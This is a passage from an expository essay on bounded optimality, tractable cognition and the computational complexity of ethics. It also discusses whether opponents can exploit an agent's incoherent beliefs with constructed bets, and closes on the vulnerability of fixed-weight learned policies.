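| Program | Right | Wrong | No answer | Expected utility if an error costs 1 | If an error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Exact search | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the policy and the search are the only programs available, the policy is bounded optimal when errors do little harm, even though it makes mistakes and the search never does. When errors do serious harm, the search is better. A faster machine might also change which program is better by letting the search finish more often.

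Finding the best program is usually too difficult, so Russell and Subramanian define a looser standard. A program is *asymptotically* bounded optimal if, on a machine that is some constant factor faster, it does at least as well as any program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. For example, suppose an agent doesn't know its deadline but must set its method's running time in advance. It can run the method for 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. When the deadline comes, the longest finished run has lasted more than a quarter of the total time. On a machine four times as fast, the agent would therefore do as well as one that knew the deadline and used the original machine.

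Bounded optimality still relies on expected utility, since V is an expected utility, but the designer does the calculation to choose a program, instead of the agent doing it to choose an action. The designer's problem may be even harder than the agent's, and training solves it only approximately and only for the training distribution. A program that is bounded optimal in one environment may do badly in another.

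In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), Iris van Rooij argues that a theory of what people compute is plausible only if the computation is feasible for the inputs people face. She counts some computations as feasible because they are fast when some feature of the input stays small, even if they take exponential time otherwise. For instance, inference in a network of 1,000 yes-or-no variables takes roughly 64,000 steps at a treewidth of 5 and 2 × 10¹⁸ at a treewidth of 50. On her view, a theory that includes such inference should also claim that the treewidth is small in practice.

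Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) extends this reasoning to moral theories. If tractability limits human moral thought, it also limits which problems we can reasonably expect someone following a moral theory to solve. Most of the problems he analyses are intractable, especially when the theory demands the best possible action, and he concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He illustrates the trade-off between speed and quality with a salad bar that has 30 ingredients. Choosing every ingredient that tastes good by itself takes 30 checks, but may combine ingredients that taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. Imagining the taste of every combination, at one per second, would take 34 years.

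These arguments are good reasons not to blame an agent for failing to do the impossible, but weaker reasons to stop measuring its losses against the ideal rule. A chess move can be the best a player could have found in the time available and still lose the game, and we need the ideal to work out the value of extra computation.

### Can an opponent exploit the errors?

A traditional argument for the ideal rule is that an opponent can make a sure profit from an agent with incoherent beliefs. Suppose an agent gives formula A a 60% chance of being satisfiable and formula B a 40% chance, and will buy or sell tickets at those prices that pay $1 if the formula is satisfiable. If A and B are either both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable, an opponent can sell the agent a ticket on A for 60 cents and buy one on B for 40 cents. The payouts cancel, and the opponent keeps 20 cents.

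The opponent has to know that the two formulas have the same answer. Checking this is intractable in general, but an opponent who builds the formulas doesn't need to check. Renaming A's variables and shuffling its clauses quickly produces a suitable B. Changes of this kind misled Llama 3.3 in Verma's experiment. An opponent can also start from a known answer, for example by multiplying two large primes and offering bets on the product's factors. Neither method needs more computing power than the agent has.

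The agent's simplest defence is to refuse the bet. Someone who offers a bet about a number they chose probably knows the answer, and the ideal rule counts the offer itself as evidence. Refusing costs the agent only the profit it might have made. In a game or a conflict, however, the agent may be unable to refuse, just as KataGo had to respond to every move.

An agent can also learn from its losses. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues describe a method for setting prices on mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. They prove that no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits against these prices while risking only a limited amount. The prices can be incoherent at any given time, so traders may still win finite sums before the prices improve. The method needs far more computation than those traders do and is much too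 slow to use.

A learned policy with fixed weights lacks both of these advantages. An opponent may use more computation to find its errors than the policy uses for each answer, and the policy doesn't improve after a loss. The opponent can therefore repeat a successful trick until the developers notice, and the total loss depends more on how quickly they respond than on how rare the error was in training.
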